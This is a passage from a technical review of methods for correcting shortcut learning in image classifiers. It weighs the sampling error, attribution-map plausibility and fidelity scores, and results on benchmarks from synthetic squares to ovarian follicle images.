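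The difference $\Phi$ can rise without the model getting any better at recognising garments. For example, if garment-only accuracy stays at 60% while cue-only accuracy falls from 90% to 40%, $\Phi$ goes from −30 to +20. Dembinsky and colleagues tested one objective that discourages confident predictions when the garment is hidden. It lowered cue-only accuracy in some settings, but often lowered garment-only accuracy too. Both accuracies should therefore appear next to the difference.

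Isolated inputs are also unlike ordinary training images, so a model may fail on a garment against a plain background only because it wasn't trained on such images. Some corrections avoid this problem by including isolated inputs in training. The objective that produced the most reliable rise in foreground preference trains the model on garments with everything else replaced by the average background, and the researchers built the garment-only test the same way. Part of the gain may therefore come from training on images like those in the test.

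Training with isolated garments improved accuracy on the complete images of the shifted test set by an average of up to 4.8 percentage points, compared with at most 1.6 for the objectives that constrain attribution maps. Both figures are probably too high, since the researchers chose the strength of each correction using the model's accuracy on the same set.

### Sampling error in small groups

The groups that matter most for these measures are often the smallest. If a group has $n$ independent test images and the model gets a share $a$ of them right, the standard error of its accuracy is approximately

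$$\text{SE}(a)=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

With 24 images and an accuracy of 67%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 82%.

This case resembles one of Delzer and Bender's medical datasets, in which a model has to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles and can use their size as a shortcut. Deep feature reweighting had the highest worst-group accuracy, at 70.8%, and four other corrections tied at 66.7%. The reported percentages suggest that the relevant test groups had 24 to 27 images, and in a group of 24 the difference between those two scores is one image.

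Small changes in accuracy can be due to chance even in larger groups. When Delzer and Bender applied deep feature reweighting to the symmetric version of their blond-hair task, average group accuracy rose from 72.7% to 73.1%, while worst-group accuracy fell from 38.2% to 35.8%. The fall may not mean that reweighting harmed the weakest group. The smallest test group had 165 portraits, so if it was the worst group both times, the fall amounts to four portraits, and the standard error of each accuracy is nearly four percentage points.

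Halving the standard error takes four times as many images, so the way a test set is divided among groups matters. In the worked example, 1,000 test images split 49%, 1%, 1% and 49% among the four groups would give the corrected model's average group accuracy a standard error of 4.8 points. With 250 images per group, it would be 1.2 points. In most of Delzer and Bender's experiments, the validation sets had only two images in a minority group. The accuracy for that group could therefore be 0%, 50% or 100%, and classifying one image correctly rather than incorrectly raised the average group accuracy by 12.5 points.

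Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the minimum of several noisy estimates. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of four groups, and each group has 24 test images, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 71% on average. Researchers should therefore report every group's accuracy and sample size, not just the minimum.

### Repeated training runs

The standard error above describes one trained model. Retraining the same network with another random seed, which changes the initial weights and the order of the examples, can give a different accuracy. To support a claim about a correction method, researchers need to repeat both the original training and the correction. If the results of $R$ runs have standard deviation $s$, the standard error of their mean is $s/\sqrt{R}$. With five runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors on either side of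 the mean, rather than the usual two.

Delzer and Bender trained one uncorrected model per dataset and applied every correction to it. The comparison is therefore fair for that model, but it can't show whether the ranking would hold for another. Their results also suggest considerable noise. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC reached an average group accuracy of 79.6% with the true shortcut labels and 86.8% with inferred labels that were almost identical. This seven-point difference is larger than many of the gaps between methods. Dembinsky and colleagues trained ten uncorrected models and five for each corrected setting, and reported medians. One failed run hardly affects a median, but without a range, a median doesn't show whether a gain of one or two points exceeds the usual variation between runs.

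More training runs don't make up for a small test set. Five models tested on the same 24 images produce 120 predictions, but if those images are unusually easy, all five scores will be too high.

In each of five runs, Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of the same starting model, one on the patched counterexamples and the other on the same images without the patch. On average, the counterexamples reduced the flip rate by 14.6 percentage points more than the unpatched images did, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.0 to 17.7. They calculated the interval by bootstrapping: they repeatedly drew runs at random from the original five, allowing repeats, and recomputed the mean each time. Such intervals tend to be too narrow with so few runs.

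All five pairs favoured the counterexamples, and a one-sided Wilcoxon test gave $p = 0.03125$. This is $1/2^5$, the smallest value the test can give with five pairs, however large the effect. A two-sided test would give 0.0625, and would need at least six pairs to fall below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

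## Why a better-looking explanation is not enough

All the measures so far need test images in which the shortcut is missing, misplaced or shown alone. Researchers without such images often judge a correction by the model's explanations instead. If the heatmap highlighted the copyright tag before the correction and highlights the horse afterwards, the correction appears to have worked. That conclusion is justified only if the new heatmap both matches what a person would use (plausibility) and reflects what drives the prediction (fidelity).

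### Measuring plausibility

Plausibility scores compare an attribution map with a mask. Let $\xi_i$ be the attribution of pixel $i$ and $E$ the set of pixels in the rationale mask. The main score in Dembinsky and colleagues' garment experiments is importance mass, the share of all attribution that lies inside the mask:

$$\text{IM}=\frac{\sum_{i\in E}|\xi_i|}{\sum_i|\xi_i|}.$$

A map that spreads its attribution evenly over the image has a score equal to the share of the image that the mask covers. If a garment fills a fifth of the image, a map with no information therefore scores 20%.

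Overlap, or intersection over union, is $|B\cap E|/|B\cup E|$, where $B$ is the region of highly attributed pixels in the map. The result depends on how many pixels the researcher includes in $B$. *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) keeps as many top pixels as the mask contains. With that choice, a random map has an overlap of about $q/(2-q)$ with a mask that covers a share $q$ of the image. This is 0.33 for a mask that covers half the image and 0.05 for one that covers a tenth, so overlaps are hard to compare between tasks with masks of different sizes.

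The wrong-reason score measures attribution on the shortcut instead of the object. Friedrich and colleagues introduced it in their comparison of six corrections. They set negative attributions to zero, rescale the rest to run from 0 to 1, and count the pixels above a threshold $\alpha$. If $C$ is the set of pixels that make up the shortcut and $\tilde\xi_i$ the rescaled attribution, then

$$\text{WR}=\frac{|\{i\in C:\tilde\xi_i>\alpha\}|}{|C|}.$$

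The square in Decoy MNIST has 16 pixels, so a score of 25% means that an average of four exceed the threshold. A pixel just above the threshold counts as much as the brightest one. Because of the rescaling, a faint response to the square can look strong if the model responds faintly to everything else.

### Measuring fidelity

To test fidelity, researchers alter the features that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, use two standard scores. Let $f_{\hat y}$ be the probability of the class that the model originally predicted, $x_{\text{top}}$ the input with only the top-ranked features left, and $x_{\text{rest}}$ the input without them. Then

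$$\text{sufficiency}=f_{\hat y}(x)-f_{\hat y}(x_{\text{top}}),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=f_{\hat y}(x)-f_{\hat y}(x_{\text{rest}}).$$

With a faithful explanation, the first difference is small because the top features are enough to keep the prediction, and the second difference is large. Ying and colleagues average each score over the top 10%, 25% and 50% of features.

Dembinsky and colleagues use the decaying degradation score (DDS). They replace 5% of the pixels at a time with the dataset's average value, once from the highest-ranked pixel downwards and once from the lowest upwards. $M_i$ is 1 if the model still predicts its original class after $i$ steps in the first order, and 0 otherwise; $L_i$ is the same for the second order. Over $n$ steps,

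$$\text{DDS}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i-M_i),\qquad w_i=\Big(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3.$$

A high score means that removing the top-ranked pixels quickly degrades the prediction, while removing the bottom-ranked ones has little effect. With 20 steps, the first five carry about two thirds of the weight.

None of these fidelity scores uses a mask. If a model relies entirely on the copyright tag and its heatmap highlights only the tag, the heatmap has high fidelity and no plausibility. A correction can therefore improve the model's strategy but lower fidelity, if the new heatmap shows what the model relies on less accurately than the old one did.

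### Judging a correction by its own explanation

A penalty on attribution trains the model to produce maps that match the mask. If researchers then judge the result with the same kind of map, they measure how well the training met its objective. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, 2023) used bounding boxes to guide networks on PASCAL VOC, the benchmark with the horse pictures. Attribution moved from the background to the objects, both in Grad-CAM maps and in the built-in explanations of a B-cos network, whose layers yield their own attribution map. This shows that the guidance changed the explanations, but showing that the networks stopped using the background takes a separate test.

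An explanation can look better while the model still relies on the wrong feature, because every explanation method simplifies the model. *Right for Better Reasons*, the paper that introduced the RBR correction, describes input gradients as only an approximation of the decision boundary. In Decoy MNIST, for example, the ten shades of the square lie 25 brightness levels apart, so a network's output could be flat at each shade and change only between them. The gradient with respect to the square would then be zero at every training image. Ross's penalty would also be zero, and the wrong-reason score from input gradients would be 0%, even though the network would be using the square to identify the digit.

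A second explanation method can catch such a case. Integrated gradients, for example, add up the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, and this path crosses the steps. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) examined corrected networks with several explanation methods. (XIL is explanatory interactive learning, in which a person corrects a model by giving feedback on its explanations.) They corrected networks on Decoy MNIST with RRR, which penalises input gradients, RRR-G, which penalises Grad-CAM maps, and RBR, which penalises influence functions. They also trained a network with all three penalties.

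| Wrong-reason score (%) according to | Uncorrected | RRR | RRR-G | RBR | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 23.1 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 15.2 | 3.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 41.3 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 17.8 | 0.0 |
| LIME | 59.8 | 32.1 | 33.3 | 37.7 | 27.9 |
| **Test accuracy (%)** | 78.9 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 99.1 | 98.3 |

RRR and RRR-G each did best on the explanation method they penalise. RRR removed the square entirely from the input gradients, but LIME still marked about a third of it. Combining the penalties lowered most scores further, but no correction used LIME in training, and the LIME score never fell below 27.9%.

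The 2023 paper's conclusion that the corrected networks still rely on wrong reasons is probably too strong. The squares in the test images have random shades, and RRR's network matched the accuracy of a network trained without squares, so the squares can hardly have affected many of its predictions. The highlighting that remains on the squares may come from the explanation methods. Grad-CAM maps, for example, are coarse, and enlarging them to the size of the image blurs their edges. The LIME score of a network that had never seen a square would show how much of the 32.1% is background noise.

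The wrong-reason score can also miss an improvement. In Friedrich and colleagues' comparison, HINT, which rewards Grad-CAM attribution on the digit, raised test accuracy on Decoy MNIST by almost 18 points, even though the Grad-CAM score on the square rose from 38.7% to 46.8%. On the clothing images, CDEP gained 18 points of accuracy while its Grad-CAM score rose from 34.8% to 39.1%. Single heatmaps were no more reliable. A Grad-CAM map of the uncorrected digit network showed no activation on the square, although its test accuracy leaves little doubt that the network used the square.

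Friedrich and colleagues also inspected 200 maps for each combination of correction and explanation method. They concluded that penalising wrong reasons does not ensure that a model uses the right ones, citing the input-gradient maps of digit networks corrected with RRR-G. This is partly because most of an image is irrelevant to the task, so a model that stops using one irrelevant region can still use many others.

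None of the six corrections raised accuracy on the skin-lesion photographs, so the explanations were the only sign of success. RRR-G reduced the Grad-CAM score on the coloured patches from 35.2% to 0.9% and the LIME score from 63.6% to 34.7%, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%. Friedrich and colleagues take the lower scores as proof that the corrections work. However, they had removed the images with patches from the test set, so the accuracy figure can show whether a model needs a patch to recognise a lesion, but not whether a patch would still cause errors. The experiment therefore leaves open whether RRR-G changed the model's behaviour or only its explanations.

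### Crosses, boxes and chest X-rays

Viviano and colleagues tested the assumption that a heatmap can be used to diagnose poor generalisation. If it can, a correction that improves generalisation should also move attribution onto the relevant region. They used one toy dataset and two sets of chest X-rays, with the same ResNet-18 design throughout, and trained each final model with ten random seeds.

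They compared an ordinary network with five corrections, all of which use a rationale mask during training:

- RRR penalises input gradients outside the mask.
- GradMask does the same with the gradient of the difference between the two class outputs.
- ActDiff makes a copy of each image with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, and penalises the distance between the activations for the image and its copy.
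- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell the two versions apart from their activations, and trains the classifier to make this impossible.
- The masked method trains only on the shuffled copies, and the network first sees complete images in the test.

The ActDiff loss is

$$L = L_{\text{clf}} + \lambda\,\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}})-o(x)\rVert_2,$$

where $L_{\text{clf}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $o$ is the vector of activations at a chosen layer. It doesn't involve an attribution map at all, so improved maps would not simply reflect the training objective.

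In the toy dataset, the class depends on whether an image contains one cross or two. In the training images, a small box sits in one bottom corner for the first class and in the other for the second. The corners are swapped in the validation and test images. The dataset has 500 training images and 128 each for validation and testing. Viviano and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a model that classifies by the box scores 0.

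The ordinary network quickly reached an AUC of 0. The corrections prevented this, although GradMask and RRR trained unstably and never reached the best performance. Across all training runs, networks with better overlap also had a higher AUC, as expected if heatmaps diagnose the problem. The masked method was an exception because it solved the task while its average map still highlighted the box, perhaps because its training images never contained an intact box and so it did not learn to ignore one.

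For the first X-ray task, recognising an enlarged heart, the researchers combined images from two collections, PadChest and NIH ChestX-ray8. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest and 90% of the healthy ones from NIH, and the researchers reversed these proportions in the validation and test sets. The mask was a circle that cut off the edges of the picture, because earlier models had often highlighted the patient's shoulder. For the second task, recognising pneumonia, the researchers planted a link between the disease and the direction in which the rays passed through the chest, either front to back or back to front. The masks were boxes around the signs of pneumonia. The training sets had 5,542 images for the first task and 2,696 for the second.

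The table gives average AUC and average overlap, with overlap calculated from integrated gradients. The last row gives results for ordinary networks trained and tested on data without the planted link.

| | Hospital link: AUC | Hospital link: overlap | View link: AUC | View link: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
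| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| No planted link | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

The pneumonia results are the clearest evidence against the heatmap as a diagnosis. ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, more than any other method, and had the lowest overlap. GradMask shared the highest overlap, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. (GradMask had still achieved something, since an AUC of 0.20 means that the uncorrected network was ranking most pairs the wrong way round.)

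The hospital results are less clear than Viviano and colleagues' summary suggests. Measured with integrated gradients, the three methods that improved AUC also improved overlap, but not in proportion. ActDiff increased overlap by 0.25 and AUC by only 0.03 (about 1.6 standard errors, with ten runs each), while the masked method increased overlap by 0.05 and AUC by 0.07. Whether the masked method increased overlap at all depends on the explanation method. Its overlap was lower than the uncorrected network's when measured with input gradients or with occlusion, which hides one patch of the image at a time.

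In the data without a hospital link, GradMask raised overlap from 0.42 to 0.48, but AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94. The maps moved towards the mask although there was almost nothing to correct. The pneumonia network trained without a view link had an overlap of only 0.10, despite an AUC of 0.76. A random map would have a similar overlap if the boxes covered a fifth of the picture, so poor overlap is weak evidence that a pneumonia classifier has learned a shortcut.

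One reason the toy result did not carry over is that the box has a fixed place outside the mask, while a hospital's equipment can affect the whole image, including the part inside the circle. Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network can also learn a filter from features inside the mask that later responds to similar features outside it. The map would then look wrong even though the network learned from the right region. They caution that they used small samples and large shifts, all in medical images, so the link between maps and generalisation may be stronger elsewhere.

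### Four measures on the same garments

Customised Fashion-MNIST, with its garments pasted onto photographs, allowed Dembinsky and colleagues to measure accuracy under a shifted cue, reliance on the garment, plausibility and fidelity in the same networks. They compared four objectives that all use the same exact mask of the garment. Two of them change the training images. One adds pictures that show only the garment, and the other hides the garment and discourages confident predictions. The other two constrain the attribution map:

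$$L_{\text{inv}}=\lVert \xi\odot(1-E)\rVert_1,\qquad L_{\text{align}}=1-\cos(\xi,E).$$

Here $\xi$ is the normalised attribution map computed from input gradients, $E$ is the mask as an image of ones and zeros, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first loss penalises attribution outside the garment. The second is smallest when the map and the mask have the same shape.

The attribution losses changed the maps most, raising importance mass by up to 14 points on average, but their average gain in shifted accuracy was at most 1.6 points. Training on garment-only images changed behaviour most, with an accuracy gain of up to 4.8 points, but had only a modest effect on importance mass. The researchers had selected each setting for its accuracy. When they selected for plausibility instead, the gains in importance mass became more consistent and the ranking stayed the same.

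Colour casts were harder to correct than patches or strongly correlated backgrounds, because a mask can't separate a tint from the garment. For the same reason, attribution can lie entirely inside the mask while the network relies on the tint. The gap between the attribution losses and the masked images was smaller on tinted pictures, mostly because the masked images did worse. When no cue was planted, none of the objectives produced a notable gain.

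Dembinsky and colleagues computed maps with six methods to see whether the improvement in the maps was specific to the method used in training. Importance mass rose similarly for the three gradient methods, which were input gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies) and integrated gradients. It rose less, and less consistently, for the three methods that alter the input and observe the output, which were occlusion, LIME and SHAP (which, like LIME, fits a simple model to predictions on partly hidden images). This agrees with the wrong-reason scores on Decoy MNIST. Agreement between two gradient methods is therefore weaker support for a correction than agreement between a gradient method and occlusion.

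Fidelity did not track accuracy or plausibility. The attribution losses improved DDS in some settings, mainly for gradient maps, but not consistently. When the background matched the garment 95% of the time, training on garment-only images improved both shifted accuracy and reliance on the garment, but DDS fell for all six explanation methods. With patches at the same correlation, combining all four objectives also increased accuracy and reliance on the garment and moved the maps strongly onto it, but DDS fell.

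Dembinsky and colleagues' explanation is that the maps changed more than the behaviour did. The uncorrected network used the patch and its maps highlighted the patch, so their fidelity was high. The corrected network was still somewhat sensitive to the patch, but its new maps no longer showed this. This explanation fits the combined objective well, but it fits the garment-only training less obviously, since that objective doesn't constrain the maps. There, DDS may have fallen because a network that keeps its prediction when some of the garment is removed will have a higher $M_i$, and so a lower DDS, even if the map ranks the pixels correctly.

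The researchers repeated the experiments with a vision transformer, a different type of network, already trained on ImageNet. Its uncorrected accuracy was generally higher, which left less room for improvement, but the main conclusions held. They compare the result to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less informative once people optimise it. An attribution map may be useful evidence about an ordinary network but much weaker evidence about one trained to produce good maps.

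### When plausibility does predict accuracy

Ying and colleagues defend a more limited role for plausible explanations. They studied visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. Their main dataset, CLEVR-XAI, contains computer-generated scenes with exact masks of the objects relevant to each question. The model receives a list of detected objects rather than pixels, and an explanation ranks these objects by importance. They measure plausibility as the rank correlation between this ranking and the one derived from the masks.

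Across models, average plausibility was only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19). The researchers then grouped about four million individual predictions by the fidelity of their explanations. When fidelity was high, predictions with the most plausible explanations were correct about 90% of the time, compared with about 12.5% for those with the least plausible explanations. When fidelity was low, plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy.

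This makes sense if the model usually answers correctly when it uses the right objects. Comparing a faithful explanation with the mask shows whether the model used those objects, but an unfaithful explanation could match the mask by accident. This may also explain why the plausible maps in the garment experiments came with so little extra accuracy. However, the percentages come from fitted curves, and Ying and colleagues note that the relationship need not be causal. Easy questions might produce both correct answers and clear explanations.

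The same experiments show that a successful correction can reduce average plausibility. VisFIS, a combination of four objectives that Dembinsky and colleagues later adapted for their garments, raised accuracy on shifted questions from 36.8% to 43.8% but lowered average plausibility from 28.8 to 22.7, where 100 is perfect agreement. The accuracy gain disappeared with random masks. An objective that only aligned the explanations with the masks raised plausibility to 37.2 and accuracy to 41.6%. Training on the relevant objects alone lowered plausibility to 16.3 but still raised accuracy to 40.9%.

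Aligning explanations thus worked at least as well here as training on masked inputs, unlike in the garment experiments. One possible reason is that the model chooses among whole objects, so a penalty on an irrelevant object applies to a unit the model uses, whereas a single pixel means little on its own. This result suggests that poor performance on pixels is not enough reason to dismiss attribution losses in general.

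The source of the rationale may matter too. Dembinsky and colleagues accept that attribution losses can help when the target reflects what causes the label, and cite work on locating crack tips in materials. There the target explanation came from the stress field around the crack, which can be specified using physics, rather than from a region someone had outlined. Plant scientists supplied the knowledge in *Right for the Wrong Scientific Reasons* (Schramowski, 2020). After they revised a network for detecting plant disease by correcting its explanations, it both classified better and used strategies that largely matched those they expected.

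Ying and colleagues also asked whether explanation scores could replace a shifted test set. Using many models trained on CLEVR-XAI, they tried to predict accuracy on shifted questions from measurements on matched ones. Matched accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with shifted accuracy. Adding the plausibility and fidelity of the explanations gave 0.861, so these scores did not improve the prediction. Matched accuracy would also be a poor substitute for a shifted test set when there is a strong planted confound, because the garment experiments showed that matched accuracy can then fall while shifted accuracy rises.

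## From planted confounds to realistic data

Since scores computed from explanations can't replace a shifted test set, researchers have to build one. This is easy when they draw the images themselves and harder with realistic data, where they control less. The experiments fall roughly into four levels of realism: fully synthetic images, real photographs with an artefact inserted, real data resampled to strengthen a natural correlation, and unmodified real data. Delzer and Bender tested the same five methods at every level, so we can see how far success on toy images carries over to real data.

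### What experimenters lose at each step

In Squares, only two brightness values matter in each image. Experimenters can generate any number of images with any combination of class and shortcut, and they know the images contain no other shortcut.

The second step is the smile task, in which the opacity of an added watermark is correlated with whether the person is smiling. The portraits come from CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 celebrity pictures, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. Experimenters can still produce two copies of a portrait that differ only in the watermark. But they no longer know everything else a network could use, such as lighting or make-up, so a change in accuracy may have several causes.

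In resampled data, the shortcut is part of the original picture, and experimenters control only how often it appears with each class. Delzer and Bender took the same portraits, made hair colour the class to predict, and selected images so that gender predicted it. They also used Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases. They took images from two hospitals, one whose images are pinker and one whose images are more purple, and selected them so that the hospital predicted cancer.

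Realistic data has no paired copies, except imitations made by a generative model. The groups also depend on labels that other people assigned, and earlier studies found some of CelebA's labels inconsistent or wrong. Selecting a small sample can also create new shortcuts. Some tissue images from one hospital have a black bar across them, and all of those in the symmetric sample happened to show healthy tissue.

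The last step uses unaltered data. The Follicles dataset contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, and a network has to tell primordial follicles from growing ones. The correct criterion is the number of layers of granulosa cells, but size is a natural shortcut because 80% of the growing follicles count as large, compared with 17% of the primordial ones. Experimenters can't strengthen this link or generate more of the rare cases, and every image they reserve for testing is one fewer for training. Delzer and Bender kept about 150 images, or 10%, for testing. The group sizes are also uncertain. Their description of the data lists 776 small primordial follicles, but their table of group labels has only 401 in the training and validation sets, and the test set is too small to account for the difference.

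### Five methods in nine settings

Each dataset except Follicles has a symmetric and an asymmetric version, in the same proportions as Squares. Every version has 800 training images and 200 validation images, including eight training images and two validation images in each minority group. Delzer and Bender chose such small numbers because medical data are often scarce, and because earlier tests of the two baseline methods had hundreds of minority images. The test sets are much larger, with 4,850 images per group for smiles and 1,700 for tissue.

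Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 from random weights for each of the nine settings, then applied the five methods to it. Three of the methods use explanations. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC act on the shortcut's direction in the activations, and CFKD adds counterfactual images. The two baselines, deep feature reweighting (DFR) and Group DRO, rely only on group labels.

The uncorrected networks had learned the shortcuts, but this was hard to see from their validation accuracy. On the symmetric tissue images, for example, the network scored 99.0% on validation data, but its average group accuracy on the test set was 55.3%. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy in percent, with the highest average in each row in bold. All methods that need group labels received the true ones.

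| Setting | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | **94.5** / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | **92.4** / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smile, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | **79.6** / 51.2 |
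| Smile, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | **86.6** / 84.4 |
| Hair colour, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | **79.1** / 52.1 |
| Hair colour, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | **87.2** / 67.9 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | **81.3** / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
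| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | **81.8** / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | **83.9** / 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine settings, RR-ClArC in two and DFR in one. The results were closer for worst-group accuracy, where CFKD came first in four settings, RR-ClArC in three, and Group DRO and DFR in one each. The best-performing method doesn't always repair the network. CFKD led on the symmetric smile task, but its worst-group accuracy was 51.2%, about the same as guessing.

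Judging how complete a repair is requires knowing the accuracy of a network trained without the shortcut. Delzer and Bender trained such networks as CFKD's teachers, but their results tables don't include the teachers' accuracy, so it is unclear whether 79.1% on hair colour is close to the best possible score.

The lead of the explanation-based methods shrank as the data became more realistic. On Squares, CFKD raised average group accuracy by 33 points (the mean of the two versions), and Group DRO, the better baseline, raised it by 10. The gains were 28 and 5 points on the smile task, and 10 and 6 over the four resampled settings. On Follicles, CFKD gained 11 points and DFR 10. Realism is only one possible reason for the smaller lead. The uncorrected hair-colour networks started above 72%, which left less to gain, and many more images were available to DFR on Follicles.

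The results on Follicles are also the least certain. In a test group of 24 images, classifying one more image correctly raises the average group accuracy by about a point, so CFKD's lead of 1.2 points over DFR amounts to one or two images.

Delzer and Bender conclude that only CFKD substantially improved generalisation on hair colour. This is true of average accuracy, but RR-ClArC raised worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 55.8% in the symmetric version and from 40.6% to 66.1% in the asymmetric one. Its average rose by only about two points each time, so the other groups must have lost accuracy, at least ten points between them in the symmetric version. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how often blond men and other rare cases appear when the model is used.

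With Squares, the researchers could also plot the decision boundary after each repair. After CFKD, the boundary was smooth and close to the ideal vertical line in both versions of the dataset. In the symmetric version, Group DRO produced an irregular boundary and made the network less accurate on the large groups, while DFR barely moved the boundary. None of the more realistic datasets allows such a plot, because two numbers aren't enough to describe a portrait or a tissue sample.

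Settings that worked on the toy images didn't carry over either. P-ClArC worked best on Squares when the projection came directly after the first convolutional layer. On hair colour, the best test results came from the fourth layer in one version and the sixth in the other, even though the shortcut was the same.

### The failure on tissue images

CFKD's worst result came from the asymmetric tissue images. Its average accuracy stayed at 75.4%, but accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. With 1,700 test images per group, this fall is too large to be explained by the choice of test images, although another training run might give a different result. Since the average did not change, the correction moved errors from some groups to another. RR-ClArC also failed to raise the average, but DFR, Group DRO and P-ClArC each raised it by about six points.

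Delzer and Bender couldn't explain this failure, because the altered images looked plausible to them. To find a fault, a pathologist would have to judge whether an altered image still shows cancer. In Squares, anyone can see whether the square has changed from dark to bright. The loss of control therefore affects the test set and also makes a failed correction harder to diagnose and fix.

### Finding the groups automatically

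Every method in the comparison except CFKD needs to know which training images contain the shortcut. In practice nobody may have recorded this, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with labels from spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), the method that had revealed the copyright tags in the horse pictures. It assumes that a network's attribution maps look alike when the network uses the same strategy, and works as follows:

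1. Compute an attribution map $h_i$ for every image, either at the pixels or at a deeper layer.
2. Measure the similarity of neighbouring maps, for example with $s_{ij}=\exp(-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, and set it to zero for maps that are not neighbours.
3. Collect the similarities in a matrix $S$, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of its row sums. Compute the eigenvectors of $I-D^{-1}S$ that have the $k$ smallest eigenvalues. They give each image $k$ coordinates, and images with similar maps end up close together.
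4. Group the images with a clustering algorithm, or plot them in two dimensions and draw the groups by hand.

The clustering algorithms almost never produced usable labels, probably because the groups differed so much in size, so Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand. The table compares the number of images they assigned to each minority group with the number that belonged there. Except in Follicles, each minority group actually contained ten images across the training and validation sets.

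| Setting | Shortcut | Images assigned | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Background brightness | 10 and 11 | 10 and 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | Background brightness | 9 | 9 |
| Smile, symmetric | Watermark opacity | 30 and 12 | 6 and 7 |
| Smile, asymmetric | Watermark opacity | No usable labels | |
| Hair colour, both versions | Gender | No usable labels | |
| Tissue, symmetric | Colour cast | 11, in one class only | 8 |
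| Tissue, asymmetric | Colour cast | 11 | 9 |
| Follicles | Size | 92 and 145 | 70 and 92 |

Only Squares had reliable labels throughout. The watermark result is surprising because SpRAy had become known for finding a watermark in horse pictures. But those tags were either present or absent, while every portrait here has a watermark and only its opacity varies. Six of the 30 images were still correct, ten times as many as expected by chance, so the maps carried some information.

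For the tissue data, the minority groups alone are not enough to judge SpRAy. In the asymmetric version, the healthy samples were split evenly between two hospitals, and SpRAy assigned only about two thirds of them to the right one, compared with the half expected from random guessing.

Sometimes the maps grouped the images by something else. In the symmetric tissue data, the black bars stood out more than the colour cast. In the hair-colour data, the clusters often followed the background colour. These may be real shortcuts, but labels based on them would direct a correction at the wrong feature.

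The labels are probably better than most users could expect, because Delzer and Bender already knew the shortcut. They tried different layers, numbers of eigenvectors and types of plot, and doubt that someone who didn't know it could have found the same clusters. The appearance of the heatmaps didn't predict the quality of the clusters. Heatmaps that made sense to a person often gave poor clusters on portraits, and unattractive heatmaps worked well on Squares.

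Worse labels usually led to worse corrections. On Follicles, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy fell from 79.8% with true labels to 68.8% with the worse ones, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. DFR lost 6.6 points and Group DRO lost 5.7. P-ClArC gained 1.7 points, which is more likely noise than a benefit of wrong labels. CFKD had the highest average in four of the five settings with usable labels for every group, because its results didn't depend on these labels.

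### Is the comparison fair?

Delzer and Bender call their work a reproducibility study, but both co-wrote the CFKD paper by Bender and colleagues, and Bender led the earlier work that introduced the method. Their study is therefore an independent test of only the other four methods. They report CFKD's failure on tissue and provide their code, but the study's design still deserves a close look.

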